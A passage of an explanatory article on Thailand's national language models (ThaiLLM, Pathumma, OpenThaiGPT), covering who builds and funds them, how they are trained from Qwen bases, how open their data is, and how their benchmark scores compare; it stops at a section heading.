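# Pathumma, OpenThaiGPT and ThaiLLM: Thailand's national language models

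## Who builds Thailand's language models, and why

Pathumma, OpenThaiGPT and ThaiLLM are large language models for Thai. Such models learn from very large amounts of text to answer questions, summarise documents and hold a conversation. The National Electronics and Computer Technology Centre (NECTEC), a state laboratory, makes Pathumma, a family of models that also covers images and speech. The Artificial Intelligence Entrepreneur Association of Thailand (AIEAT), a group of AI companies, makes OpenThaiGPT, which has been called OpenThai since version 2.0. Newer versions of both are built on ThaiLLM, a shared model from a national project led by the Big Data Institute (BDI), a public body.

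A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often only part of a word. During training it practises predicting the next token, and the training software adjusts its parameters, the numbers that hold what it has learned. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has not yet learned to follow instructions. A model has open weights if anyone may download its parameters, whether or not the developers publish their data. Thai developers now rarely start from scratch. They take a base model released by another company, in most cases one of the Qwen models from China's Alibaba, and train it further on a large body of mostly Thai text, a step called continued pretraining. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. For ThaiLLM, BDI and its partners do the continued pretraining once, with public money, and other teams do their own post-training on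 top.

### The organisations

Two ministries share the government's work on language models. The Ministry of Digital Economy and Society (the digital ministry) oversees BDI and the fund that pays for ThaiLLM. The Ministry of Higher Education, Science, Research and Innovation (the science ministry) oversees the National Science and Technology Development Agency (NSTDA), which is NECTEC's parent and also runs the national supercomputer centre. The others involved are banks and a private computing company.

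| Organisation | What it is | Part in Thai language models |
|---|---|---|
| BDI | Public organisation under the digital ministry | Coordinates ThaiLLM and gathers its training text |
| Digital Economy and Society Development Fund (DEF) | Public fund linked to the digital ministry | Pays for ThaiLLM |
| NSTDA | State research agency under the science ministry | Parent of NECTEC; runs the supercomputer centre ThaiSC and its machine, LANTA |
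| NECTEC | State electronics and computing laboratory | Makes Pathumma; partner in ThaiLLM and in the first OpenThaiGPT |
| Vidyasirimedhi Institute of Science and Technology (VISTEC) | Research university | Partner in ThaiLLM |
| AIEAT | Association of AI companies | Makes OpenThaiGPT; partner in ThaiLLM |
| Artificial Intelligence Association of Thailand (AIAT) | AI association | Partner in ThaiLLM and in the first OpenThaiGPT |
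| SCB 10X | Lab owned by the Siam Commercial Bank group | Makes Typhoon, with one version built on ThaiLLM |
| KBTG | Technology arm of Kasikornbank | Makes THaLLE, with one version built on ThaiLLM |
| Siam AI | Private company with large Nvidia computing clusters | Agreed with NSTDA to build a separate Thai model |

The description of roles within ThaiLLM comes from *BDI, Nation Group back ThaiLLM to boost digital sovereignty* (2026), published by The Nation, one of the project's data suppliers. Thian counted seven teams, including Mahidol and Chulalongkorn universities, in *Thai government to launch local-language LLM this September* (2025). The group of people involved is small. For example, when OpenThaiGPT started, Thepchai Supnithi spoke for the project, directed NECTEC's AI research group and represented AIAT.

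Private companies had already launched several Thai models by early 2025, but BDI's director, Tiranee Achalakul, told Thian that a government agency's job was to provide "basic infrastructure" on which others could build. She also wanted the project to continue even if the government lost interest, and BDI was then discussing a consortium, under a private-sector manager, that would supply engineers to maintain the model.

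### From OpenThaiGPT to ThaiLLM

OpenThaiGPT came first. In May 2023, half a year after ChatGPT appeared, *Creating a Thai language AI tool* (Leesa-nguansuk, 2023) described a partnership of NECTEC, AIEAT, AIAT and ThaiSC to develop an open Thai chatbot. Its early test version had 3.74 billion parameters, and the team planned version 1.0.0, with up to 10 billion, for mid-2023.

NECTEC followed in 2024 with Pathumma, a model intended for state documents and official Thai. On 6 June 2025, NSTDA signed an agreement with Siam AI. According to The Thaiger's *Thailand invests 300 million baht in Thai AI language model*, the agreement called for a 7-billion-parameter model within three months, with NECTEC contributing its experience of models that combine text, images and speech. It is unclear whether Siam AI met that deadline. In May, Siam AI had also agreed to develop a Thai model with Naver Cloud,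 a South Korean company, by the end of 2025.

ThaiLLM has a better documented timetable. BDI opened a repository for Thai text in November 2024, and Tiranee promised the first model for September 2025. According to Thairath's *BDI Advances in 2026 with Launch of ThaiLLM* (2025), BDI had released base models of 8 and 30 billion parameters by 11 December, so they were less than three months late. BDI then promised public access in January 2026, including a Playground website where anyone could try the model. ThaiLLM formally launched on 20 April.

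The Nation's *ThaiLLM launched to strengthen Thailand's national AI capacity* (2026) listed four assistants then available, from NECTEC, AIEAT, SCB 10X and KBTG, all built on the smaller ThaiLLM model. None came from Siam AI, though the reported terms of its agreement did not require the company to build on ThaiLLM.

### Who paid for what

Press reports give several sums for "the Thai language model", which belong to different projects. ThaiLLM received 80 million baht (about US$2.5 million) from DEF in the 2024 fiscal year, according to The Phuket News' *New B80m project to build AI infrastructure* (2026), a reprint of a Bangkok Post report, although the project was new to the public in May 2026. Thian had earlier relayed a newspaper report that a 20% cut had left ThaiLLM with about 90 million baht, which implies an original budget of about 112 million. The difference between the 90 million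 and 80 million figures may be a further cut or only loose rounding.

Siam AI committed 300 million baht of its own money to the model it agreed to build with NSTDA. The Thaiger's headline names "Thailand" as the investor, which makes a private company's money look like the state's. An earlier phase of the same work cost 20 to 40 million baht, and The Thaiger does not say who paid for it. Neither sum is part of ThaiLLM's budget.

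Eighty million baht is very little for a national language model. Tiranee explained that companies had already gathered much of the Thai text and there were plenty of open models to start from, so the main thing left to buy was computing power.

### The case for a Thai model

Officials usually start with a statistic about how little Thai data there is. Tiranee said in January 2026 that English supplies more than 40% of the data behind most AI systems and Thai only 0.4%. In September BDI's acting head of research used almost the same figures, but for text on the internet, according to Post Today's *ThaiLLM กับก้าวสำคัญสู่สิทธิและคลังความรู้ AI ของประเทศไทย* (2026). The Phuket News puts Thai at under 0.05% of the internet, less than an eighth of that share. None of these accounts gives a source for its number. Thai's share is small in all of them, but a small share of an enormous body of text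 can still be a lot of Thai, and the percentage alone doesn't show how well a foreign model handles the language.

BDI's acting research head accepted that foreign models can communicate in Thai, but complained that their answers often miss the context and character of Thai people. NSTDA likewise points to dialects, slang and cultural setting, and Tiranee has said that ThaiLLM should do well on Thai law and local knowledge rather than compete with companies that invest billions. This claim is narrower and more plausible than "foreign models do not understand Thai", but it needs tests. Thian supports it with a 2024 Georgia Tech study in which chatbots often gave irrelevant or contradictory answers to health questions in languages other than English. The researchers tested Spanish, Chinese and Hindi, but not Thai.

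Cost is another argument. An agency or startup that runs ThaiLLM on its own machines pays no fee per token, as Tiranee points out, though it does have to pay for the machines. The digital ministry's permanent secretary, Patchara Anuntasilpa, has called the model an urgent economic necessity because Thailand's digital economy grows by 3 to 4% a year, while the whole economy grows by 1 to 2%. Those growth rates are a reason to care about digital industry in general, but they do not show that it needs a Thai base model.

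The remaining arguments concern dependence on foreign technology. BDI's acting research head warned that relying on it alone puts the continuity of services and the handling of personal data at risk. Officials at both ministries want sensitive records, such as those of hospitals, to stay on computers in Thailand.

"Sovereignty" is the usual word for all this. It covers at least four kinds of control, over data, computers, model weights and skills, and having one does not guarantee having the others.

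Control of data means that a hospital's or a ministry's text never leaves the country. ThaiLLM can offer this because it runs on ThaiSC's supercomputer, but a foreign open-weight model could run there too. The digital ministry plans a similar service from February 2027, which will give developers free access to leading open-weight models on Nvidia hardware in Thailand and keep the processing data in the country, according to Post Today's *AiPASS 3.0 ผนึก NVIDIA เปิดโอกาสคนไทยสร้างนวัตกรรม AI* (2026).

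The state has the LANTA supercomputer, and Siam AI has its own cluster. That cluster uses Nvidia chips, so a foreign supplier still decides whether Siam AI can buy more.

Holding a model's weights is the best protection against being cut off, since no foreign company can withdraw a model that an agency has already downloaded. A downloaded copy of Qwen would protect the agency as well as ThaiLLM would. With either model, Thai developers have no say in whether Alibaba releases the next Qwen.

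Officials also want Thais to gain skills, which the country cannot get by downloading a model. Thepchai made this argument at the outset, saying in 2023 that Thailand should be "a technology producer rather than just a user", and NSTDA now writes of moving from consumer to creator. NSTDA says over 700 students and researchers have joined training programmes since late 2025. (The Nation's launch report gives the same figure as the number of people who took part in developing ThaiLLM, which seems to be a misreading.) Of the officials' reasons, skills and local context are the ones that require Thais to train a model themselves. Thailand could achieve most of the other aims by running somebody else's model domestically.

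### Buying foreign AI at the same time

While launching ThaiLLM, the government was also spending far more on access to foreign models. TH-AI Passport, a digital ministry scheme, is meant to give up to 5 million Thais free access to paid AI services for one year. Thai PBS World's *Government’s controversial AI scheme raises eyebrows* puts the contract at 1.621 billion baht, signed on 7 April 2026, two weeks before ThaiLLM's public launch. The money comes from DEF, which also funds ThaiLLM, and is about twenty times ThaiLLM's 80 million baht.

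The great majority of the services come from foreign companies. In June The Nation described a plan for 12 models, developed with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. By the launch on 28 August, the scheme offered more than 30 models from 14 developers. Spring News' launch report (2026) lists, among others, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, Google's Gemini Pro and Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro. The scheme has since added Google's business service, Gemini Enterprise. Registration was first due to open on 5 June but opened on 19 August. Xinhua's *Thailand launches state-backed AI access scheme after 1.3 mln sign-ups* (2026) reports that more than 1.3 million people registered in under two weeks.

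Much of the criticism concerned the contract. Pawoot Pongvitayapanu, an opposition member of parliament, told the house in May that officials had arrived at 5 million users by dividing the fund's leftover balance by 300 baht per user. He objected that spending from this fund needs no cabinet approval, that bidders had only 34 days, and that the bidding companies had also set the reference price. The minister, Chaichanok Chidchob, replied that he was not responsible for procurement, and that it had taken five months and included public hearings. He said he had used the fund because his government took office too late for the annual budget.

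Other critics doubted the product. The state pays 324 baht per person per year, or 27 baht a month, a small fraction of the usual US$20 monthly subscription. The security specialist Prinya Hom-Anek expected something between a free and a "pro" version. Thairath's *TH-AI Passport Value Questions Raised Experts Concerned Foreigners Collect Big Data* (2026) reported similar doubts after trials, and a worry that foreigners would collect Thai users' data.

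The opposition's shadow cabinet raised the objection most relevant to Thai models. Spring News reported on 15 June 2026 that it wanted the scheme cancelled and argued that 1.6 billion baht could go into building an industry instead of buying from one. It also planned to file a complaint with the anti-corruption commission.

Before the launch, the ministry amended the contract so that the state pays per active user, which means the final bill may be lower than the 1.621 billion baht ceiling (Bangkokbiznews, 2026). Users who want to keep access to the better models must earn points each month by taking courses. The ministry promised to store personal and usage records in Thailand, but prompts go to AI companies at home and abroad after software masks personal details. The companies may not keep the prompts or train on them. These contractual protections are weaker than the physical control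 that officials cite as a reason for ThaiLLM.

Chaichanok supports buying AI models because he thinks using them matters more than owning them. He said at the launch that competition between countries will depend on which best develops its people to use AI, not on which has the most advanced technology. Only 12.4% of working-age Thais used generative AI in early 2026, against 17.8% worldwide and 63.4% in Singapore. If the aim is to raise Thailand's share quickly, it is sensible to buy the best available models rather than take the slower route of training a Thai base model.

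Officials have also presented the two policies as parts of one plan. According to the Government Public Relations Department's *MDES Accelerates ThaiLLM Development to Power Homegrown AI and Boost Digital GDP*, the 5 million free places cover ThaiLLM as well as global platforms, and wider use is supposed to help refine the Thai model. Patchara said usage data would flow back into it. So far, the two policies seem only loosely connected. Spring News did not include ThaiLLM among the models it named at the launch, and the December announcement of the scheme's next stage does not mention it either. The August privacy assurances did not cover whether ThaiLLM's developers may use people's prompts.

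The science ministry, which oversees NECTEC, has a smaller arrangement with OpenAI. On 28 August, the day TH-AI Passport launched, they announced an eight-week accelerator for ten Thai startups in health and education. OpenAI's *Supporting Thailand’s next generation of AI startups* (2026) lists mentoring, access to its latest models and US$2,000 in credits for each team. The science minister, Yodchanan Wongsawat, gave a reason similar to Chaichanok's, that Thailand's position will depend on turning advanced technology into products people trust, as well as on access to it. Thairath's *Yotchanan” Directly Deals with OpenAI to Launch Asia’s First Global AI Accelerator* (2026) also cites the needs of an ageing society and the hope of making Thailand a regional centre for startups. Some of the ten teams came from a Bangkok hackathon that OpenAI held earlier in the year with AIAT, a ThaiLLM partner.

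## How the models are made, and what is published

NECTEC's current Pathumma text models went through three rounds of training, each by a different organisation. Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a base model with 8 billion parameters. The ThaiLLM project trained it further on new text and released the result as ThaiLLM-8B, which NECTEC then turned into an assistant. AIEAT, SCB 10X and KBTG used other methods to make their own assistants from ThaiLLM-8B.

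### From Qwen to ThaiLLM

Continued pretraining repeats the next-token practice that produced the original base model. The training software checks how much probability, p, the model gave to the token that actually follows. Over a passage of T tokens, the error is

L = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The software adjusts the parameters slightly so that L falls, then takes the next passage. Nobody has to write questions or mark answers, so the developers mainly need text and computing power. *Mangosteen* (Phatthiyaphaibun, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues, 2025), which describes a comparable Thai project, reports training an 8-billion-parameter model on 47.4 billion tokens in about 36 hours, using 64 H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips. At that speed, ThaiLLM-8B's 63.6 billion tokens would take roughly 3,000 chip-hours.

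ThaiLLM-8B was published on 3 December 2025, according to its page on Featherless, a commercial hosting service (*ThaiLLM-8B*, 2025). Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and sell the model.

The larger ThaiLLM model began as a different Qwen model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, according to AGIcafet's *ThaiLLM-30B-NVFP4*, which documents a compressed version. The model has about 31 billion parameters but uses only 3.3 billion of them for any one token, so it runs faster than its size suggests. ThaiLLM also offers this model's weights for download. *ThaiLLM-30B-IQ (Medical)* is a medical assistant made from the larger model, and its developers published their training command.

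### The training text

The ThaiLLM project's model card, the page that documents a released model, breaks down the smaller model's corpus:

| Text | Tokens (millions) | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|
| English web text | 24,000 | 37.7% |
| Thai web text | 31,526 | 49.6% |
| Curated text, in total | 8,054 | 12.7% |
| – research articles | 4,186 | 6.6% |
| – news | 1,701 | 2.7% |
| – business and finance | 736 | 1.2% |
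| – education | 576 | 0.9% |
| – law | 468 | 0.7% |
| – social | 211 | 0.3% |
| – conversation | 81 | 0.1% |
| – medical | 43 | 0.07% |
| – government | 40 | 0.06% |
| – travel, code and other | 12 | 0.02% |

More than a third of the text is English. The card doesn't explain why, but a model trained only on new material tends to lose some of what it learned earlier, and mixing in English is a common precaution. However, the technical reports *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* from KBTG (Lertpiya, Khamnuansin and colleagues, 2026) and *Typhoon-S* from SCB 10X (Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai, 2026) both describe the whole corpus as Thai.

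NSTDA gives a much higher figure of "over 100 billion tokens of high-quality Thai data". The card supports at most 39.6 billion for the 8-billion model, even if every curated token is Thai. The 30-billion model could have used a larger corpus, but its token count has not been published. NSTDA may instead have added the two training runs together. If both used the same corpus, the total would be about 127 billion tokens, but that counts every text twice and includes the English. Until the project documents the larger model's data, 39.6 billion is the highest figure for Thai text that the published evidence supports.

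Web pages make up 87% of the corpus and, according to the card, come from FineWeb2, a public collection covering more than 1,000 languages. FineWeb2's creators cleaned it with general rules rather than rules for Thai. Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues found gambling advertisements, pornography and duplicates in the Thai portion, and their filters removed more than half of its documents. The card mentions no further cleaning by the ThaiLLM project, so the model may have been trained on some of this material.

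Officials hope that ThaiLLM will do well on Thai law and serve government agencies. Legal text makes up 0.7% of the corpus, but at 468 million tokens there is still a great deal of it. The 40 million tokens of government documents seem like too little for a model meant to serve agencies. The Phuket News reports that BDI's National Data Bank received large donations from the National Research Council, the National Library and the Office of the Council of State, but the card does not identify donated texts. BDI has since arranged to receive news and analysis from Nation Group, which could improve a later version. The Nation describes the arrangement as BDI's first formal partnership with a media organisation.

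### How NECTEC makes Pathumma

In December 2025, NECTEC released Pathumma 2.0.0, its first assistant built from ThaiLLM-8B. Featherless' *Pathumma-ThaiLLM-qwen3-8b-it-2.0.0* (2025) describes a general Thai assistant that can take in 32,768 tokens at once but gives no details of its training data.

More is public about Pathumma Think 3.0.0, which followed on 26 January 2026. NECTEC used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on prompts paired with good answers. The calculation is much the same as in pretraining, but the text shows an assistant responding to a user. NECTEC did this in two stages, according to Featherless' *Pathumma-ThaiLLM-Think-3.0.0* (2026).

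The first stage covers instructions, general Thai tasks, science and tool calling. Its data includes the Thai instruction dataset WangchanX-FLAN and a synthetic set of tool calls. Tool calling lets a model use other software. An application gives the model a list of functions, such as one that looks up the weather in a given city. When a question requires that function, the model writes the function's name and the city in JSON, a format that programs can read. The application runs the function and returns the result, which the model uses to write an answer.

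In the second stage, NECTEC trained the model on mathematics, programming and further tool calls, this time with the reasoning written out before the answer. It used two Nvidia datasets, OpenMathReasoning and OpenCodeReasoning. It also trained the model to reason in Thai by distillation, which means training one model on another's output.

Three of the four datasets that Featherless names cover tool use, mathematics or programming rather than Thailand. Most of the local knowledge presumably comes from ThaiLLM's pretraining, but Featherless gives the datasets as examples, so NECTEC may have used other Thai material.

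### Other assistants from the same base

KBTG used the cheapest method, which was to average models instead of training them further. Lertpiya and colleagues combined ThaiLLM-8B with Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's own assistant, which also descends from Qwen3-8B-Base. The general formula is

λᵢ = wᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼ

W_merge = Σᵢ λᵢWᵢ = W_base + Σᵢ λᵢΔWᵢ

Wᵢ is the full set of parameters in model i, wᵢ is the importance that the developers give it, and ΔWᵢ is the difference between that model and the shared base. With two models of equal importance, this becomes

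W_merge = W_base + ½ΔW_Qwen3-8B + ½ΔW_ThaiLLM-8B

The merged model therefore gets half of the changes that taught Qwen to follow instructions and half of those from training on the ThaiLLM corpus. An ordinary computer without a GPU can do the averaging.

KBTG tested the result on O-NET, Thailand's national school exams, at grade 9 (M3) and grade 12 (M6). It ran each model with and without written-out reasoning:

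| Model | M3 | M6 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 66.0% | 54.5% |
| Merged model, no reasoning | 70.7% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 70.6% | 59.0% |
| Merged model, reasoning | 72.0% | 66.1% |

The M6 gains are more convincing than the M3 gains. KBTG dropped questions with images, which left 224 at M6, so a gain of seven or eight points means about 16 or 17 more correct answers. M3 has only 125 questions, and the gain there with reasoning on is about two answers. Since the merge added only ThaiLLM's changes, the M6 result is fairly direct evidence that the continued pretraining helped with Thai school subjects.

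KBTG then averaged in a third model, its own finance version of Qwen3-8B, to make the THaLLE assistant offered at the ThaiLLM launch. With reasoning on, this model scored 84% on the Thai investment consultants' exam, against 60% for Qwen3-8B, a difference of six questions out of 25. Without reasoning, the three-way merge scored 57.2% on M6, below the two-way merge's 62.3%, perhaps because each model now contributed only a third of its changes.

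SCB 10X trained its assistant, Typhoon-S, in two steps. Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai began with supervised fine-tuning on 340,000 examples: 200,000 general instructions in English, 100,000 examples of tool use, and 40,000 examples in Thai. For the Thai set, they translated real users' English prompts and added prompts from existing Thai collections. A much larger Qwen model wrote the answers. They kept only answers that passed automatic checks and received a high enough score from the model.

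The second step, on-policy distillation, used 160,000 examples and a larger Qwen model as teacher. In a quarter of the training steps, Typhoon-S wrote its own answer and the teacher calculated which tokens it would have considered likely at each point. The remaining steps used ready-made answers. In both cases, the software reduced the difference between the two models' probabilities:

D(teacher ‖ student) = Σᵥ p_teacher(v) · log [p_teacher(v) / p_student(v)]

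The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. A model that practises on its own answers learns to recover from its own mistakes, which it cannot learn from perfect examples alone. In preliminary experiments on a plain Qwen base, the score for replies in natural Thai with some English mixed in was 65.4 after fine-tuning alone and 93.4 after distillation. When the researchers left out the 40,000 Thai examples, a small part of the training data, from the fine-tuning, the score was only 34.4.

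The whole process took about two days on a single server with eight H100s. On five Thai tests, Typhoon-S averaged 71.2 against 66.7 for Qwen3-8B. In one of them, the model searches Wikipedia to answer 100 questions. Typhoon-S scored 37 on that test and Qwen 23, which accounts for 2.8 points of the 4.5-point lead. Typhoon-S also did better on Thai chat and exams, but it followed Thai instructions less well.

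Qwen3-8B is clearly ahead of Typhoon-S when English tests are included, so the researchers' description of the two as "comparable overall" is generous. The Typhoon-S paper gives two conflicting pairs of averages, 49.99 against 54.02 in a table and 51.88 against 54.72 in its caption. Averaging the fourteen individual scores by the paper's stated method gives about 59 for Typhoon-S and 64 for Qwen. Typhoon-S trails most in programming, where it scored 33.5 and Qwen scored 63.4.

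OpenThaiGPT's developers made their version by merging Qwen3-8B and ThaiLLM-8B, then fine-tuning all the parameters, according to Featherless' *OpenThaiGPT-ThaiLLM-8b-instruct-v0.7.2-research-preview* (2025). The fine-tuning examples include step-by-step reasoning and several wordings of the same question, so that the model can recognise a question however a user phrases it. The model specialises in Thai history, culture and government information, and the developers warn against using it for advanced mathematics or competitive programming.

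All these projects relied on Alibaba's Qwen for more than the original base model. KBTG and OpenThaiGPT mixed Qwen's finished assistant into their own models, SCB 10X used Qwen models to write examples and act as the teacher, and the tool-calling dataset behind Pathumma has "qwen3" in its name. A Thai base model reduces the work left for Thai developers, but so far they have borrowed much of the assistant's behaviour from Qwen.

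### The earlier versions

Before ThaiLLM, NECTEC and AIEAT adapted Qwen2.5 separately. NECTEC continued pretraining the 7-billion-parameter base model on Thai and Chinese text to produce OpenThaiLLM-Prebuilt. It then fine-tuned this model on instructions to make the text part of Pathumma 1.0.0, according to NECTEC's *PathummaLLM-text-1.0.0-7B*. NECTEC intended it mainly for answering questions from supplied documents, reasoning and producing text in a fixed format.

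Pathumma 1.0.0 also had an audio model and an image model. According to The Nation's *Pathumma* (2025), the audio model transcribes Thai and English speech, describes background sounds and detects a speaker's emotion and gender. The image model describes pictures, extracts text from them and answers questions about them. NECTEC used the LANTA supercomputer for the work and offered the models through a website, a programming interface and downloads. It has also released separate Thai speech-recognition models and a preview of a second image model. The ThaiLLM versions of Pathumma handle only text.

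The OpenThaiGPT team first continued pretraining Llama, Meta's open-weight model family, and added Thai tokens to its vocabulary. It dropped both steps for version 1.5 in November 2024. In *OpenThaiGPT 1.5*, Yuenyong, Viriyayudhakorn and colleagues (2024) explain that they did so because Alibaba's Qwen2.5 already supported Thai and their computing power was limited. They instead fine-tuned Qwen2.5 chat models on more than 2 million Thai instruction pairs, using eight H100 GPUs from Siam AI.

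They saved computing with LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters W fixed and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B, whose product is added to them:

W_new = W + (α/r) · BA

The team set r, which limits the size of the change, to 64, and the scaling factor α to 128. They used a large Llama model to generate some of the examples by writing variations of existing instructions and questions about Wikipedia articles. A second copy of the Llama model graded these examples, and the team kept those with high ratings. About a fifth of the data was in English, to preserve the trained model's ability in that language.

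Versions 1.6 and R1 came next. *OpenThaiGPT 1.6 and R1* (Yuenyong, Chay-intr and Viriyayudhakorn, 2025) describes 1.6 as a general model made by merging, and R1 as a model trained for reasoning in several stages.

### New models that skip ThaiLLM

AIEAT's newest general model does not use ThaiLLM. Viriyayudhakorn (2026), the chief executive of iApp Technology, announced OpenThai 2.0 on 27 August as a joint release by his company and the association. It starts from Qwen3.8-27B, a newer Alibaba model that reads images as well as text, and has no continued pretraining step. According to iApp Technology's *OpenThai2.0* (2026), the developers ran three rounds of LoRA fine-tuning on about 143,000 examples:

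- The first and largest round used 92,893 examples of reading and explaining Thai handwriting, books, gazettes and government documents.
- The second used multiple-choice questions with written-out reasoning, drawn from Thai legal and government texts.
- The third used instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit or a set number of bullet points. The developers kept an example only if a program confirmed that the answer met them.

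Fine-tuning caused two faults that the developers fixed in the days after release. Version 2.0.0 had lost some of its ability to answer questions about Thailand from memory, and the developers restored this ability three days later. The next update added a safety guardrail. On 1 September, they fixed the second fault, which was that the model sometimes referred to an article that was not there because some of its training answers had done the same.

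Moving to a newer Qwen model gave OpenThai 2.0 better general abilities and the ability to read images, but nothing from ThaiLLM's training carried over. Any shared base model built on someone else's model has this problem. Each time Alibaba releases a better one, BDI must either repeat the continued pretraining or let ThaiLLM fall behind. Lertpiya and colleagues make a similar complaint about the cost of retraining specialised models whenever a new open model appears.

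SiamGPT-32B's developers also skipped continued pretraining. They translated difficult English instruction sets into Thai with Google's Gemma 3 model and automatically checked that the answers followed the instructions. They then fine-tuned the model on this small dataset, mainly to make its Thai more stable and its behaviour consistent over long conversations.

OpenThai 2.0 Legal, released a month before the general model, is built on Nvidia's Nemotron rather than Qwen. Featherless' *openthai2.0 legal thaillm nemotron 3 nano 30b a3b* describes continued pretraining on Thai statutes and court rulings before the later stages. The developers evidently thought this step was still worthwhile for a subject as narrow as Thai law.

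### What is open

Anyone can download and reuse the weights of the current main models, but few developers publish enough for an outsider to repeat or properly check the training.

| Model | Weights | Training data | Code and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThaiLLM-8B | Apache 2.0 | Totals by category; most curated text unavailable | Model card, without the settings for continued pretraining |
| Pathumma Think 3.0.0 | Apache 2.0 | Names of some datasets | Short description of the two stages |
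| KBTG's two-model merge | Apache 2.0 | None needed for the merge | Technical report with merge settings |
| Typhoon-S | Apache 2.0 | Public | Public code and technical report |
| OpenThaiGPT on ThaiLLM | Apache 2.0 | General description | Short description of the method |
| OpenThai 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Description and row counts | Detailed model card with main settings |

Typhoon-S is the most open of these assistants. In *Typhoon-S-ThaiLLM-8B-Instruct*, SCB 10X presents reproducibility as one of the project's aims. OpenThaiGPT has been less open with its data. For version 1.5, which used more than 2 million pairs, Yuenyong and colleagues named two Thai datasets totalling about 15,000 rows and described over 30 others as proprietary.

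Thian reported in 2025 that BDI would release ThaiLLM's corpus and toolkits along with the model. As of December 2026, BDI does not appear to have released the full corpus. A small set of medical articles from it is public and appears among the sources of *Thai-English Corpus* (2026), a collection by a Hugging Face user. Outsiders can also download FineWeb2, though they can't tell exactly which pages ThaiLLM used. The main missing part is the 8.1 billion tokens of curated text. Some of it may belong to publishers or donors who haven't agreed to redistribution, but BDI could still publish a list of sources.

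Mangosteen shows that a Thai corpus of similar size can be published openly. Researchers at VISTEC (a ThaiLLM partner) and other institutions released all 47.4 billion tokens, along with their filtering code and the models they trained. Singapore's National Research Foundation funded the work.

The team adapted Dolma, a set of data-cleaning tools from the American non-profit Ai2. Some of its rules fail on Thai. The English filter, for instance, looks for a full stop at the end of a sentence, which Thai does not use. Ai2's *How researchers adapted Dolma for better Thai language models* (2026) adds that removing duplicates by sentence or paragraph deleted almost everything, so the team compared whole documents and web addresses instead. The team also removed pages in which less than half the characters were Thai, news snippets that end in "read more", and adult and gambling content. This cut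 one large web collection from 202 million documents to 25 million.

To check the filters, the researchers trained small models on 10 billion tokens from each stage of filtering. The score for writing in Southeast Asian languages rose from 3.1 on raw text to 12.3 after the quality filters, fell to 6.6 when the team removed duplicates, and ended at 10.6 on fully filtered text. The filters clearly helped with raw web text, but the case for further cleaning the Thai part of FineWeb2 is weaker, because it improved the average on one group of tests and slightly lowered it on another.

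Openness also limited what Mangosteen could include. The team accepted only public-domain text and text with a suitable licence, and found 1.5 billion tokens outside the general web collections, compared with ThaiLLM's 8.1 billion. The team is negotiating with agencies and rights-holders for more than 10 billion additional tokens.

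## What tests of the models show

Most published test scores for Thai models come from the teams that made them. A high score alone doesn't show that Thai training worked, because the Qwen models they were built on could already do a lot in Thai. It is more useful to compare a Thai model with the model it was built on, using the same questions and scoring. On exams, the Thai models usually score slightly higher. In the most thorough test so far, which uses Thai court cases, some do better than a comparable Qwen model and some do worse, and every assistant built on ThaiLLM scores poorly.

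### ThaiLLM-8B against Qwen

The ThaiLLM project compared its smaller base model with Qwen3-8B-Base on multiple-choice questions. For each question, the software checked which answer the model gave the highest probability of coming next. One of the tests was ThaiExam, which combines four sets of school and university-entrance exams with an exam for investment advisers. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models also uses ThaiExam for a public ranking, described in its *ThaiExam Leaderboard in HELM* (2024).

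| Test | Task | Qwen3-8B-Base | ThaiLLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThaiExam | Thai exams | 31.3% | 56.9% |
| Belebele-Thai | Questions about a short passage | 38.8% | 84.5% |
| M3Exam | School exams | 58.0% | 63.7% |
| M6 exams | Grade 12 exams | 53.8% | 55.9% |
| MMLU, Thai | General knowledge | 62.6% | 64.6% |
| XCOPA-Thai | Choosing a likely cause or effect | 82.2% | 83.4% |
| XNLI-Thai | Whether one sentence follows from another | 75.3% | 66.7% |
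| MMLU, English | General knowledge | 76.9% | 75.7% |

The ThaiExam and M6 rows are recalculated from the individual exams. The project gives ThaiLLM's ThaiExam average as 48.3%, but the five exam scores average 56.9%. The lower figure looks like an error in the table, because the project's overall average of 68.9% across the eight tests is correct only if the ThaiExam average is 56.9%. With 48.3%, the overall average would be 67.8%. The project therefore understated ThaiLLM's gain on ThaiExam.

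A more serious problem is that Qwen's scores on two of the tests, Belebele and ThaiExam, are suspiciously low. Belebele questions have four options, so its 38.8% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. In 2024, Yuenyong and colleagues gave 200 of the Thai questions to the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, an older and slightly smaller model, which answered 158 (79%) correctly. The first Pathumma, also made from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, scored 77.8%, according to Featherless AI's *Pathumma llm text 1.0.0*. The newer Qwen model is unlikely to read Thai only half as well. On two of the ThaiExam papers, it scored 14% and 17%, below the 20% or so expected from guessing on five-option questions.

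The likely cause is the answer format. A base model may have learned the answer but not give it in the form that the scoring software looks for. Further training could then raise the score sharply by teaching the model that form, even if it adds little knowledge of Thailand.

ThaiExam and Belebele account for almost all of ThaiLLM's nine-point lead in the overall average. On the other six tests, gains and losses nearly cancel out, for an average gain of 0.2 points. Some of the ThaiExam improvement is probably real, because Qwen scored well above chance on the O-NET school exams and the investment exam, and ThaiLLM still beat it by 18 and 19 points. KBTG's merged model also did better than Qwen on grade 12 exams. But the size of the improvement is uncertain until somebody repeats the comparison with a format both models can handle.

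ThaiLLM also scored lower on some tests. Its grade 12 mathematics score fell from 40.9% to 27.3%, which matches a drop from 9 to 6 correct answers on a 22-question paper. The 8.6-point drop on XNLI is less likely to be due to chance, since that test normally has thousands of questions. The project's summary mentions the mathematics result but not the XNLI result.

### Why small exams mislead

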